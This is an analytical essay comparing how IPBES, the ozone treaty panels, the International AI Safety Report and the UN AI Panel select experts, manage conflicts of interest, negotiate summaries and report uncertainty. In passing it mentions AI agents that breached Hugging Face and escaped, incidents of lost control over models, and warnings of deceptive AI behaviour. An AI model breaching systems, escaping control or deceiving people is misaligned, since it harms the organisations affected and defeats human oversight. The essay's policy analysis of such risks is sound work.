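IPBES faced this problem in 2014, when the author list for its pollinator assessment became known. One lead author worked for Bayer and another for Syngenta. Both companies sold neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that many scientists suspected of harming bees. CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association, had nominated both.

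*Biodiversity reports need author rules* (Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs, 2014), a letter published in *Nature* that December, raised the issue of appointing company staff. Other scientists defended the appointments, arguing that company staff brought different knowledge and could carry the findings back to their employers. *Pollinator assessment* (Anne Larigauderie, 2015) gave IPBES's reply on 15 January. The Plenary, meeting that week, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy after the assessment's authors had begun work.

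Like TEAP's policy, the IPBES policy separates conflicts of interest from strongly held views, which it calls "bias". But it gives the decision to a committee of nine instead of the expert's colleagues. Three members come from the elected Bureau and one from each of the five UN regions, and the organisation that hosts the secretariat appoints the ninth, a legal expert. The committee examines each candidate's form before appointment. Candidates can sometimes resolve a conflict by selling an investment or staying out of certain discussions. Those who can't resolve it cannot take part, although they can ask the Bureau for a review. The forms are confidential, so outsiders can see who employs an author but not how the committee assessed that employment.

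Under TEAP's rules, the Bayer and Syngenta employees would have had to disclose their jobs. A reasonable person could easily see a conflict in any passage about insecticides, though the case is weaker for a passage about how pollination affects crop yields. TEAP could have admitted both experts, kept them out of decisions on pesticides, and still asked them how companies test chemicals on bees. A biologist who had publicly opposed neonicotinoids would not have had a conflict for that reason alone, but would have had to disclose a job with a group campaigning against them.

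This would have mattered most for the Syngenta employee, who was a lead author of the chapter that covered pesticides. The French researcher Gérard Arnold later criticised the first draft's review of the evidence on pesticides' toxic effects. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *The first version of the IPBES report in question*, the authors partly corrected the section after independent experts reviewed it. The episode is evidence that outside review can catch problems, but it does not establish that Syngenta influenced the draft, because the chapter had ten authors.

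Research on genetically modified crops provides stronger evidence that commercial ties matter. Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, examined 672 articles on crops engineered to resist insects. They found conflicts of interest in 40% of the articles, and outcomes favouring the crop company were 50% more frequent in those articles than in the rest. The comparison doesn't show that the money changed the results, since companies may prefer to fund research that already looks promising. It also concerns original studies, whereas an assessment has many authors and reviewers who can object.

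Disclosure can also fail in bodies that take it seriously. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study*, examined the 20 experts who wrote a 2016 report on these crops for the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. They found that six had reportable financial conflicts and that the report disclosed none of them. Schwab also had an interest, as an employee of Food & Water Watch, a campaign group critical of genetically engineered crops, but the paper disclosed that affiliation.

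IPBES continued to work with companies after the dispute. CropLife's chief executive wrote to name a vice-president as the association's contact for IPBES (Di Tommaso 2021). The IPBES assessment of business and biodiversity had a coordinating lead author from Pollination, an investment and advisory firm.

### How the two AI bodies chose their experts

The Chair of the AI Safety Report appoints its writers and a group of senior advisers, with recruitment help and advice from the secretariat. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set these procedures for the first report. The procedures do not limit how many writers may share a nationality or an employer. They call for openness about contributors' interests but do not specify who decides whether an interest is a conflict. The first full report had 96 expert co-authors, according to Global Relay's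 *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*.

This arrangement makes it easy to add a specialist when a new danger appears. But a government that distrusts the Chair, or the country that appointed him, has no separate body to check his choices. Governments can nominate only the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. The UK government's July 2025 list shows that they nominate different kinds of people. China named a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the United States a lawyer from its Department of Commerce, and Japan the chief technology officer of Sony.

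The UN chose the members of its AI Panel more formally. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN organisations reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the UN's digital office. He then recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, about one applicant in 65. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

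Unlike a candidate for TEAP, an applicant to the panel did not need the support of their own government. This helps experts whose governments dislike them, but it gives those governments less reason to feel the panel is partly theirs. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Secretary-General need only give "due consideration" to nominations from states.

The resolution also bars UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The UN's June 2025 draft applied this limit only to nationality, and its July draft only to affiliation. The final text applies it to both, which makes sense because the nationality limit stops a state from dominating the panel, and the affiliation limit stops a company or university from doing so.

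The limit on nationality is less strict than it looks. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two Americans and two Chinese, but at least ten of the 40 members work for American universities or American-owned companies, including experts from Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. None of the members from other countries lists a Chinese employer. An official in Beijing might reasonably care more about the members' employers than their nationalities. Limiting the number of members who work in any one country would address that concern, but it would disadvantage developing countries whose best researchers have moved abroad.

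The United States objected to the panel for other reasons. A US representative complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The complaint has some basis, because the UN's account gives the criteria and the number of applicants but not how reviewers weighed one criterion against another. A published matrix of expertise like TEAP's would have made the choices easier to defend, but it probably would not have satisfied the United States, which also objected to giving international bodies authority over AI.

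Some members also have close ties to governments. The Russian member works for Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Japanese member chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. TEAP would probably require members to disclose comparable work for a government on ozone policy. Such ties may matter as much as shares in an AI company when rival powers must trust the assessment.

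| Body | Who nominates | Who selects | Who appoints | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Assessment Panel (1989 terms) | No separate step | The panel's chairs | The panel's chairs | Widest possible geographical balance |
| TEAP | Parties | Meeting of the Parties | Meeting of the Parties, for up to four years | About half from developing countries, as a goal; no current representatives of parties |
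| IPBES author teams | Governments and organisations | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, after a conflict check | At most 20% from organisations' nominations |
| AI Safety Report writers | No separate step | The Chair | The Chair | No stated limit by nationality or employer |
| UN AI Panel | Applicants themselves; states may also nominate | UN Secretary-General, after review by three UN organisations | UN General Assembly, for three years | At most two per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |

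### Employees of frontier AI companies

The UN AI Panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank, but lists nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind develops some of the most capable models, so the panel already has to decide how to treat members whose employers' products it assesses.

The main argument for including such people is that they know much that is hard to learn elsewhere. Researchers at the leading companies train models that outsiders have never used, and they see safeguards fail before anyone publishes a paper about it. For a similar reason, TEAP has relied on industry experts for decades. Company staff may also take a finding more seriously if a respected colleague helped write it.

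Confidentiality weakens this argument, however. An employee who may not reveal unpublished results can't put them in a report, even as a panel member. The employee can still offer judgement, such as a warning that a published test is easy to game, or that a method which works on small models fails on large ones. This is valuable, but academics and independent testing organisations have some of it too.

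One objection to having AI developers' employees as authors is financial. A finding that a kind of model is unsafe to release could cost its developer a great deal, and many AI researchers hold shares in their employer. The ozone treaty's technology panel (TEAP) can reduce this problem by balancing members from companies that sell competing substitutes, because each has a reason to challenge the others' exaggerations. AI developers also compete and disagree about matters such as open-weight models. But they may all prefer a report that describes their safeguards as adequate, and adding employees from more companies would not correct that bias.

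Competition also causes conflicts of interest. The UN panel had members from Google DeepMind and Meta, but none from OpenAI, when it wrote its September brief on the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face. Both companies compete with OpenAI and could gain if readers thought its models unusually dangerous. TEAP's definition of a conflict covers an unfair advantage to a member's employer as well as impaired objectivity. Experts from competing companies would therefore have reason to stay out of decisions about the incident, though they might be the best people to ask how the agents escaped.

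The UN panel's members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests as candidates and throughout their terms, but the panel's July 2026 report did not include these declarations. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) see no evidence that companies have captured the panel, but they argue that readers should not have to take this on trust. They want published declarations from every member, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on recusal. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from someone opposed to having a panel.

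Publishing the declarations seems the easiest of these changes. The European Union already publishes them for a panel of 60 experts that helps enforce its AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. No more than three members may come from any one country. Most are academics, and the rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

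The EU panel can still discuss frontier AI. In October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, and on AI systems that help to improve themselves. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Former employees have inside experience and no longer draw a salary from the company, but their knowledge goes out of date and they may still hold shares. The EU panel can also warn regulators about particular models, so an employee of a company under scrutiny would have a more direct conflict of interest there than on a body that only assesses research.

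Excluding company staff therefore looks too strict for an assessment of AI, and full membership without a recusal rule looks too lax. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups write about their own areas and that an expert committee draw on their work for the annual report. The same division could be used for company staff, although the proposal was not about them. They could draft technical passages and answer questions in a working group, while people without such interests decide on the findings about their employers or competitors. Company staff should also be able to raise problems unprompted, because the independent experts might not know what to ask.

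Someone would still have to decide who has a conflict, and could abuse that power. If the 40-member UN panel used TEAP's three-quarters rule, recusing a member would take 30 of the other 39 votes, so ten members could block it. A committee like the one at IPBES could act more easily. But governments, or people they elected, choose most of that committee's members, and American and Chinese officials might use a similar committee on AI to remove each other's experts. A few independent specialists in research ethics, chosen before any dispute and required to publish their reasons, would be harder for either government to use in this way.

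## What governments may change before publication

Choosing authors gives governments only indirect influence over the text, but some bodies also let governments change the wording before publication. IPBES gives them the most power. Its member states negotiate every summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, and any one of them can hold up the whole text. The ozone panels and the two AI bodies don't give governments this power, though governments can influence them in other ways.

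### Four grades of clearance

The IPBES rules name four kinds of official clearance, each involving a different amount of government control, although their names mean much the same in ordinary English.

| Grade | Who gives it | What it means | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel and Bureau | The authors followed the procedures | All IPBES documents |
| Acceptance | Plenary | The text is comprehensive and balanced, though governments have not discussed its sections or lines | Full assessment reports |
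| Adoption | Plenary | Governments endorse the text section by section | Synthesis reports, which combine several assessments |
| Approval | Plenary | Governments have discussed and agreed every line | Summaries for policymakers |

Validation confirms only that authors followed the required procedure, not that their conclusions are correct. The other three grades require consensus in the Plenary, so a single member can block any of them. For a regional assessment, the governments of that region clear the text before the full Plenary does.

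The acceptance procedure exists partly for practical reasons. According to the rules, the length and technical detail of the chapters limit how far a meeting could change them, and the coordinating lead authors are responsible for the content. Governments do not clear IPBES technical papers at all. Their authors finish them with the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which acts as an editorial board. According to IISD, members discussing future work in February 2026 considered what impact a document can have without government approval.

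The IPBES rules define approval as "detailed, line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus". Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2024, describe IPBES approval as typically less detailed than the IPCC's line-by-line scrutiny, a distinction the rules do not support. Earlier IPBES sessions may have been quicker, but in both sessions held since that paper appeared, delegates worked through the text a sentence or a line at a time.

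### What the authors can and cannot stop

Before a summary reaches the Plenary, outside experts review a first draft of the chapters. Governments and experts then review a second draft, along with a first draft of the summary. Governments can also send written comments on the final version. According to the IPBES guide for authors, these comments help the authors prepare for the meeting but do not lead to a new draft, so a government that still objects must raise the matter at the Plenary.

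The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *At the interface of science and policy* (2026), written by observers of the February 2026 session in Manchester, describes how delegates negotiate the text. The chair reads out a line and a delegate proposes a change. The assessment's authors, who sit on the stage, accept or reject the change based on the evidence in the underlying chapter. Disputed words stay in square brackets until the chair is confident that everyone agrees. Observers may watch these sessions, but journalists may not.

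Most statements in a summary carry the number of the chapter section that supports them, so an author can turn to that section and check whether a proposed wording fits. For example, *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment of the impact and dependence* (Jones, Polasky and colleagues, 2026), which governments approved in Manchester, cites section 5.3.2 of the full report for its figures on harmful subsidies.

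Requiring the summary to be consistent with the chapters protects it much better from false statements than from omissions. If a delegate proposes a claim that the chapters contradict, the authors can cite the chapter and refuse. But deleting a true sentence usually leaves the rest of the summary consistent with the chapters. The authors can argue that the sentence matters, but it stays only if every government agrees. In an AI assessment run this way, a state whose companies publish open-weight models could not make the authors write that the models' safeguards are permanent, but it could block any mention that users can remove them.

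After the chapters are accepted, the authors may make minor editorial corrections and any changes needed for consistency with the approved summary. The lead author must list the consistency changes in writing. These changes prevent the summary from contradicting the chapters, but they can also put phrases negotiated by diplomats into chapters that governments supposedly did not reword.

### How the ozone panels keep negotiation out of the text

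Others have little chance to alter the findings of TEAP's committees before governments receive them. Under the terms of reference from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, TEAP reviews each committee's final report and forwards it to the Meeting of the Parties without modification. TEAP can attach comments, but it can correct facts and tidy the language only if the committee's co-chairs agree. It therefore cannot rewrite a committee's finding that, for instance, a foam-making chemical has a workable substitute.

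Governments have no right to see the drafts. Only members and people designated by TEAP or its committees can see them, and observers may not attend the meetings. After publication, any member of the public can send comments to a committee's co-chairs, who must respond. TEAP or the committee can correct a factual error in a published report only after receiving documents that support the correction.

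Under the 1989 terms, the Scientific Assessment Panel's executive summary also stays with the experts, because the panel's own chairs prepare it.

Governments still bargain hard over the treaty decision that follows the assessment. A government that finds a phase-out too expensive can argue for a later date without disputing the chemistry. The parties can also leave the text alone because they have already set the questions and, in TEAP's case, appointed the members.

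IPBES has no treaty of its own in which governments could settle their differences afterwards, so the summary is the main text they can contest. They also know that negotiators elsewhere may quote it. AI is closer to biodiversity than to ozone in this respect. If governments could approve an AI summary line by line, they would probably bring to it the kinds of disputes that ozone negotiators leave for the treaty negotiations.

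### Windhoek, December 2024

IPBES members met in Windhoek, Namibia, to approve two summaries in one week. The nexus assessment, on biodiversity, water, food and health, had taken 165 experts three years. The transformative change assessment examined the underlying causes of biodiversity loss, including colonialism and the global economic system. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2024), an account from IISD's conference reporting service, reports that the nexus assessment caused more trouble, although many delegates had expected the opposite.

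Governments had three opportunities to comment on the nexus drafts before they met in Windhoek, where they still disagreed about meat consumption, armed conflict as a cause of biodiversity loss, and the effect of subsidy reform on trade. Some developing countries objected to the label "food first" for a scenario in which pursuing food production damages the environment. Some delegates objected to the title because climate change was the only one of the five linked subjects missing from it, but others insisted on keeping the title agreed at the scoping stage, and it stayed.

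A dispute over trade nearly ended the talks. Some delegations would not accept a passage linking consumption in one country to environmental damage in others through the supply of food and other goods, and one frustrated delegate invoked the rules of procedure. The negotiations, which co-chair Douglas Beard called "painful," took about twice the scheduled 16 hours, but the negotiators reached agreement and the Plenary approved the summary without further comment.

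The Earth Negotiations Bulletin concluded that the experts had preserved the document's scientific integrity, although some participants complained that the text was "overly caveated". The approved summary still stated that biodiversity is declining in every region. It also linked unequal human well-being to decisions that favour short-term returns for a few people.

Negotiations on the transformative change summary went more smoothly until the last day. Brazil had sent a single delegate, who could not attend both sets of talks, and had reserved the right to reopen any text agreed in its absence. It now asked for several changes, mostly on trade and subsidies, and called wording that might seem to endorse trade measures a "red line". Luxembourg replied that red lines come from science. Egypt suggested recording Brazil's comments in the meeting's report and leaving the summary as it was, but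 Brazil insisted on its right to a decision by consensus. A small group met in private and agreed on four amendments.

The way Brazil had reopened an agreed text led the EU's representative to speak of "a loss of trust" in the approval process, although the nexus talks had been harder. The EU wanted governments to raise their concerns during the earlier reviews. The Netherlands had warned of opening "a pandora's box", since other delegations had also given up wording they cared about.

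### Manchester, February 2026

The Manchester session had only one summary to approve, on how businesses depend on and affect biodiversity. Its authors had already dealt with over 6,000 review comments. IISD lists seven subjects on which delegates still disagreed, and the approved text shows how they settled the main ones.

Some governments wanted the summary to state how much harmful public subsidy and private investment goes to particular industries, and others strongly opposed this. Jones and colleagues kept the global totals. They estimate that $7.3 trillion of public and private finance directly harmed nature in 2023, including about $2.4 trillion in public subsidies, while only about $220 billion supported conservation and sustainable use. They do not divide these totals by industry, but mention "considerable differences" and refer readers in a footnote to the full report and a UNEP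 publication. The summary does state that lobbying by businesses and trade associations often supports harmful subsidies.

Delegates also disagreed about "free, prior and informed consent", the principle that communities should be fully informed about a project and able to accept or refuse it before it starts. The summary includes the consent of both Indigenous peoples and local communities in the checks that businesses should make, but adds "in accordance with national legislation". A company in a country whose law requires no such consent could read those words as an exemption. An international forum of Indigenous peoples welcomed the assessment's recognition of their knowledge but denounced its failure to recognise their right to self-determination.

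Governments disputed the links between biodiversity loss, climate change and pollution in two key messages, but the links stayed in both. One message calls all three "interconnected". On another disputed point, the summary says all businesses are responsible for addressing their effects on biodiversity, but calls the level of each one's responsibility "a societal decision". A footnote says this depends on global goals and on national policies and laws.

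Governments also asked for additions, and at their repeated request the summary highlights alternatives to conventional economic growth, including the circular economy and degrowth. The text that went to the Plenary had a heading with missing words, which stated that existing methods and data "already and can further inform decisions". The UN had not yet edited the document, but the gap looks like the result of a late amendment.

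Members decided to give governments an extra review of the chapters and summaries of the next two assessments. They also expect to negotiate those summaries one after the other, which should help small delegations. The extra review may bring out objections sooner. But three rounds of comments did not prevent the crisis over the nexus summary, and a government may prefer to hold its objections until the final meeting, when it has the most bargaining power.

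### What approval gains and costs

A government that has agreed to a summary word by word cannot easily dismiss it later as other people's opinion. Pouget and colleagues argue that this political support helps IPCC findings enter national and international policy directly. They also value the negotiation itself, because participants go on to work in other international forums and on policy at home. In Windhoek, China's delegation welcomed the report's insights and praised the small group that settled Brazil's objections. It would be very useful if American and Chinese officials had agreed to the same sentence about losing control of AI systems.

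Approving a summary does not fully bind a government. Brazil accepted the amended summary in Windhoek but immediately had a statement recorded that nothing in it changed existing obligations under trade law. Only 97 of IPBES's 147 members had registered for the session, and 73 of them, about half the membership, submitted valid credentials. A government can also leave IPBES, as the United States has announced it will do.

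The main drawbacks of consensus are vetoes, weaker wording and delay. One delegation can hold up a text that all the others support, whether its objection is scientific or meant to protect an export industry. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that IPCC sessions, which also use consensus, have come close to collapse over disputed evidence.

Line-by-line approval is meant to give every government a share in the text, but it also favours those that can send several negotiators with good English. Small delegations in Windhoek struggled to follow two sets of talks, which did not always have interpreters. In Manchester, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Niger complained that the full summary was not available in all the UN's official languages when the Plenary approved it.

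Beard warned in Windhoek that it might become "tougher and tougher" to recruit people who volunteer years of work and then see governments rewrite it. An AI assessment could have even more trouble recruiting, because many of the experts it needs have demanding, well-paid jobs elsewhere.

### Comparing the wording before and after

Most complaints about weaker wording come from people close to the process. *Transformative change in a nexus world* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Biodiversity and Conservation*, argues that national interests shaped the Windhoek negotiations more than science did, and that "bureaucratically-driven wordsmithing" weakened the authors' language. It also says both assessments are ready for governments to use. Scientists who care about a text may see even a harmless edit as damage, so the complaint needs checking against the wording.

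The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records what Brazil requested on the last day in Windhoek and the four amendments that followed, which allows a small comparison of the two.

| Brazil's request | Result in the four amendments |
|---|---|
| Replace "repurposing resources" with a reference to more sustainable business models | Governments should eliminate, phase out or reform harmful subsidies, which "could allow" them to redirect the money to nature |
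| Delete a paragraph on unequal exchange between countries and the regulation of supply chains | The passage on regulating supply chains stayed, with a condition that supporting measures be equitable and inclusive |
| Add that only two or three articles supported reducing production and consumption | No such amendment |
| Replace "corporate due diligence and trade agreements" with sustainability standards | No such amendment |

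The remaining amendment added a reference to a just transition and the protection of livelihoods. None of the four reversed a scientific finding. "Eliminating" a harmful subsidy is arguably stronger than "repurposing" it, although moving the money to conservation became only a possibility. Some participants still regretted that the references to reducing consumption and to research on unequal exchange were weaker. The comparison covers only the final day, and the working group had already spent most of a week changing the text.

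Brazil's point about the two or three articles also deserved a scientific answer. If the claim really rested on so little evidence, readers should have known, whatever Brazil's motive. Although government scrutiny can weaken well-supported claims, it can also reveal when a claim lacks support.

In Manchester, governments kept the figures on subsidies by industry out of the document most officials read, though the figures remained in the full report. Together the two sessions suggest that negotiation is more likely to remove details and add conditions than to introduce errors. This is to be expected, since authors can reject false statements but cannot make governments accept every true one.

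Pouget and colleagues report an accusation that the search for political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions about the effects of climate change too optimistic. They think political interests are especially likely to dilute findings when experts must estimate the probability of future scenarios. But they do not compare the scientists' drafts with the approved summaries, so it is impossible to know whether governments introduced the optimism or the scientists' drafts were already too cautious. If the accusation is right, an AI assessment would be very vulnerable to the same pressure, since many of its most important findings concern systems that nobody has yet built.

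Researchers could test this more thoroughly at IPBES, which publishes the review drafts, the comments and the authors' responses once the Plenary has accepted a report. Changes made during the Plenary meeting are harder to attribute to particular governments because much of the bargaining takes place in small groups.

### The AI Safety Report: comments without a veto

Governments can influence the text of the AI Safety Report through argument, but they have no vote on it. In February 2024, the UK government published rules for the first report that required the Expert Advisory Panel to meet at least twice while each report was being prepared. The secretariat collected the panel's comments and coordinated the edits. The Chair had to seek consensus among the panel's members, but if they could not agree, he decided everything, including the final wording.

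Panel members also saw a near-final version. Anyone who still disagreed could have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix, and the UK government kept this option in its July 2025 notice. Ireland's representative used it for the interim report, objecting that the general tone was "excessively negative". Under the IPBES rules, the same objection could have delayed the summary until the authors changed the tone. Instead, readers could see both the text and Ireland's objection and judge between them.

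The weakness of this arrangement is that no government has agreed to the findings. The UK government expects panel members to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, but a member who has lost an argument with the Chair may do so reluctantly. Other governments also didn't agree to give the Chair the final say; as Pouget and colleagues point out, the UK set the procedures alone. A hostile government could therefore object to the process without finding a mistake in the science.

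### The UN AI Panel: control over everything but the text

Governments have no power over the wording of the UN AI Panel's reports, because General Assembly Resolution 79/325 contains no step at which they review, accept or approve a draft. They can criticise the work when the co-chairs update the Assembly or the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, but the resolution does not require the panel to change anything in response.

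Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covered the panel's first report without criticism and quoted Bengio's warning about growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so this suggests that a report can be received respectfully in Beijing without line-by-line approval. The coverage does not commit the Chinese government to any of the findings.

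Governments had argued over how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, along with a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries, he writes, strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke may favour his own side's case, but the dispute shows that some governments do not see their exclusion as neutral. Many developing countries have few companies or laboratories through which to influence AI, so a formal role for governments matters more to them.

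Pouget and colleagues had recommended almost the opposite design. They proposed that governments and scientists produce the UN report together, as at the IPCC, and that independent scientists write a separate, faster report on advanced AI. They feared that a UN report led by scientists alone might dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the panel's report if two thirds of its members supported each amendment. The council would also approve the final version, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority. No single state could block publication, but a large enough coalition could rewrite a finding against the authors' advice, and the United States or China could lose a vote and reject the result. The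 proposal would therefore give up much of the value of approval, which comes from the most powerful governments agreeing to the wording.

The resolution leaves governments considerable power over the panel itself, beyond appointing its members. The panel has to rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, so donors can make its work easier or harder. The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, the year the first comprehensive report is due. The members will write that report knowing that a government that dislikes it cannot change its text but can argue for a weaker panel or none at all.

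Governments will also have a separate text to negotiate. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Governments could then do some of their bargaining over that text instead of over the panel's findings, as they do with treaty decisions on ozone, although common understandings carry much less weight than a treaty.

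The resolution also left the panel to write most of its own procedures, so the panel could give governments a larger role. It could send them a draft, set a short deadline for written comments, and publish each comment with the authors' response, as IPBES does for its reviews. Governments could then put their disagreements on record and get a reasoned answer, but they could not keep a finding out of the report.

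## How disagreement and uncertainty are reported

A recorded disagreement helps readers only if they can see what it is about. Experts may disagree because hardly anyone has studied a question, because good studies have reached different results, or because they accept the same results but care about different consequences. New research can settle a dispute that arises from a lack of evidence, as further measurements helped to do for unexplained emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting chemical. It can also settle a conflict between studies if someone works out why their results differ. But research cannot settle how much risk a government should accept in return for cheaper food or better medicine.

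An assessment should therefore report each kind of dispute differently. If the evidence is thin, readers need to know how little there is and what kind of study would help. If studies conflict, they need to see the results side by side, along with any differences in the methods or the people studied. If the dispute is about values, authors can describe each position and the reasons for it, but a label such as "low confidence" would wrongly suggest that more data could settle it.

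### The IPBES confidence terms

A confidence term is a fixed phrase that tells readers how strong the evidence for a finding is and how far experts agree. The IPBES guide for authors has four main terms:

| | Weak or limited evidence | Strong and plentiful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| **Low agreement** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

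A finding is "well established" if several independent studies agree or a comprehensive synthesis supports it. It is "established but incomplete" if experts generally agree but the studies are few or address the question imprecisely. It is "unresolved" if several independent studies reach different conclusions, and "inconclusive" if it is little more than a suggestion. Agreement includes the wider literature and outside experts, so authors cannot raise a rating just by agreeing among themselves.

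The pollinator assessment, for instance, uses "well established" for the finding that wild bees on farmland are much scarcer a few hundred metres from field margins and patches of natural habitat than close to them. It uses "established but incomplete" for the finding that losing pollinators harms the reproduction of wild plants.

The main advantage over a simple scale from low to high confidence is that "inconclusive" and "unresolved" are separate categories. A government that reads "inconclusive" might fund the first good study. If it reads "unresolved", another study of the same kind may not settle the question, and it would do better to fund research into why the existing studies disagree.

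Authors must use the terms in the summary for policymakers and in the executive summary of each chapter. IPBES suggests that each author write down a rating privately before the team discusses it, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident. The authors must then write a "traceable account" in the chapter that describes the evidence and explains their rating. A reader who doubts a line in the summary can trace it to the chapter and then to the original studies.

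IPBES has a separate scale for the probability of an outcome, for use when data or models allow an estimate. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, and "very likely" means above 90%. The two scales measure different things, since it can be well established that an event is unlikely. Unfortunately, "virtually certain" appears on both. On the probability scale it means above 99%, and on the other it means very robust data and almost no disagreement.

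A more serious problem is that IPBES advises authors to avoid the terms "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible, by rewriting findings in terms of what is known. This makes a summary easier to use, but it also encourages authors to leave out current disputes. An AI assessment that followed the advice closely would have little to report about loss of control, where governments most need to know what experts dispute. IPBES does warn authors not to leave out unlikely but very harmful events just to make consensus easier.

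### Views that a rating cannot capture

The IPBES guide gives organic farming as an example of a dispute that depends partly on values. People judge its effects differently depending on whether they care more about wild nature beyond the farm or wildlife on it, and more about total food production or local damage. The guide classes this as a source of low confidence, which is slightly misleading, because two people can be equally sure of the crop yields and still disagree. Its practical advice that authors acknowledge and document the different frameworks is better.

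The IPBES rules require lead authors to identify disparate views that have "significant scientific, technical or socioeconomic support" and give the arguments for them. Lead authors must also discuss what minority opinions and contrasting evidence imply for decisions. If reviewers and authors disagree about something major, the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel can try to resolve the disagreement, but reports should still describe controversial views that matter to the policy debate.

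The rules do not define "significant", so the authors decide which views qualify. This lets them leave out an unfounded view held by one person. In AI, however, it could also lead them to leave out a view that may have few supporters only because few people have worked on the question. An AI body could instead judge a view by whether it is supported by published evidence or by an argument that other experts have examined, regardless of how many people hold it.

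### One million species

The best-known number that IPBES has published reached the public without its confidence term. The top of the press release for its first global assessment, in May 2019, included the line "1,000,000 species threatened with extinction" (IPBES, 2019), and newspapers around the world repeated it.

Nobody had counted a million such species. Biologists have named only about 1.7 million species of animals and plants, as Purvis explained in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*, and specialists had checked the extinction risk of roughly 100,000. The rest of the estimate was extrapolation, which the Australian environmental group STEP set out for its readers in *How did the IPBES assessment come up with the figure*. In simplified form, it works as follows:

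1. Assume that about 8 million species of animals and plants exist, of which 5.5 million are insects.
2. In the groups that specialists have studied thoroughly, about 25% of species are threatened. Applied to the 2.5 million species that are not insects, this gives about 625,000.
3. Assume that 10% of insect species are threatened, which gives another 550,000.

The total is a little under 1.2 million, which IPBES reported as around 1 million.

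The estimate for insects is the weakest part. Physics World's *Humans drive sixth mass extinction wave* reported that the evidence supported only a "tentative" figure of 10%. The total would fall to about 900,000 if the true share were 5%, and rise to about 1.7 million if it were 20%. The number of species is also uncertain, and STEP mentions estimates from 3 million to over 100 million. IPBES's *The global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019) rated the figure of 1 million "established but incomplete" in its summary for policymakers. That rating seems fair, if perhaps a little generous for the half that depends on insects.

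Critics questioned the estimate of a million threatened species and, because of it, the credibility of IPBES. The Red List, the standard international register of extinction risk, included only about 27,000 threatened species. Comparing the two figures is misleading because the Red List covers only species that someone has assessed, and the IPBES estimate was meant to include the others. But readers could hardly have known this at the time, because IPBES had released only the summary. The traceable account that should have answered the critics was in a chapter they couldn't yet read, so, as Purvis acknowledged in *A million threatened species?*, it "wasn't clear where the figure" came from.

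Purvis, a biologist at the Natural History Museum in London, replied to the critics in 13 questions and answers, disclosing that he had worked on the estimate. He called many of their arguments "empty or bogus". But some of the doubts were reasonable, because "threatened" covers species at very different levels of risk, and a headline about extinction can lead readers to take the number as a forecast that all of them will die out.

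*Biodiversity and species extinction*, a later paper by two of the assessment's authors, draws lessons from the dispute and stresses that biodiversity has many meanings. A count of species treats an unnamed beetle the same as a fish that a coastal town depends on. Purvis wrote that the public responds more to extinctions than to damaged habitats. So the number was uncertain, and IPBES had also chosen to put species loss first partly for its public appeal. Better insect data would narrow the uncertainty about the number, but would not show that species were the right thing to count. IPBES could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing the chapter with the summary and adding to the headline that about half the total rested on a tentative figure for insects.

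### Minority views on TEAP

The terms of reference for TEAP, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, contain no scale of confidence. They require TEAP and its committees to develop their reports through consensus, and the reports "must reflect any minority views appropriately". Unlike the IPBES rule, this one does not require a view to have significant support, so in principle one member of a committee of 20 could have a dissent recorded.

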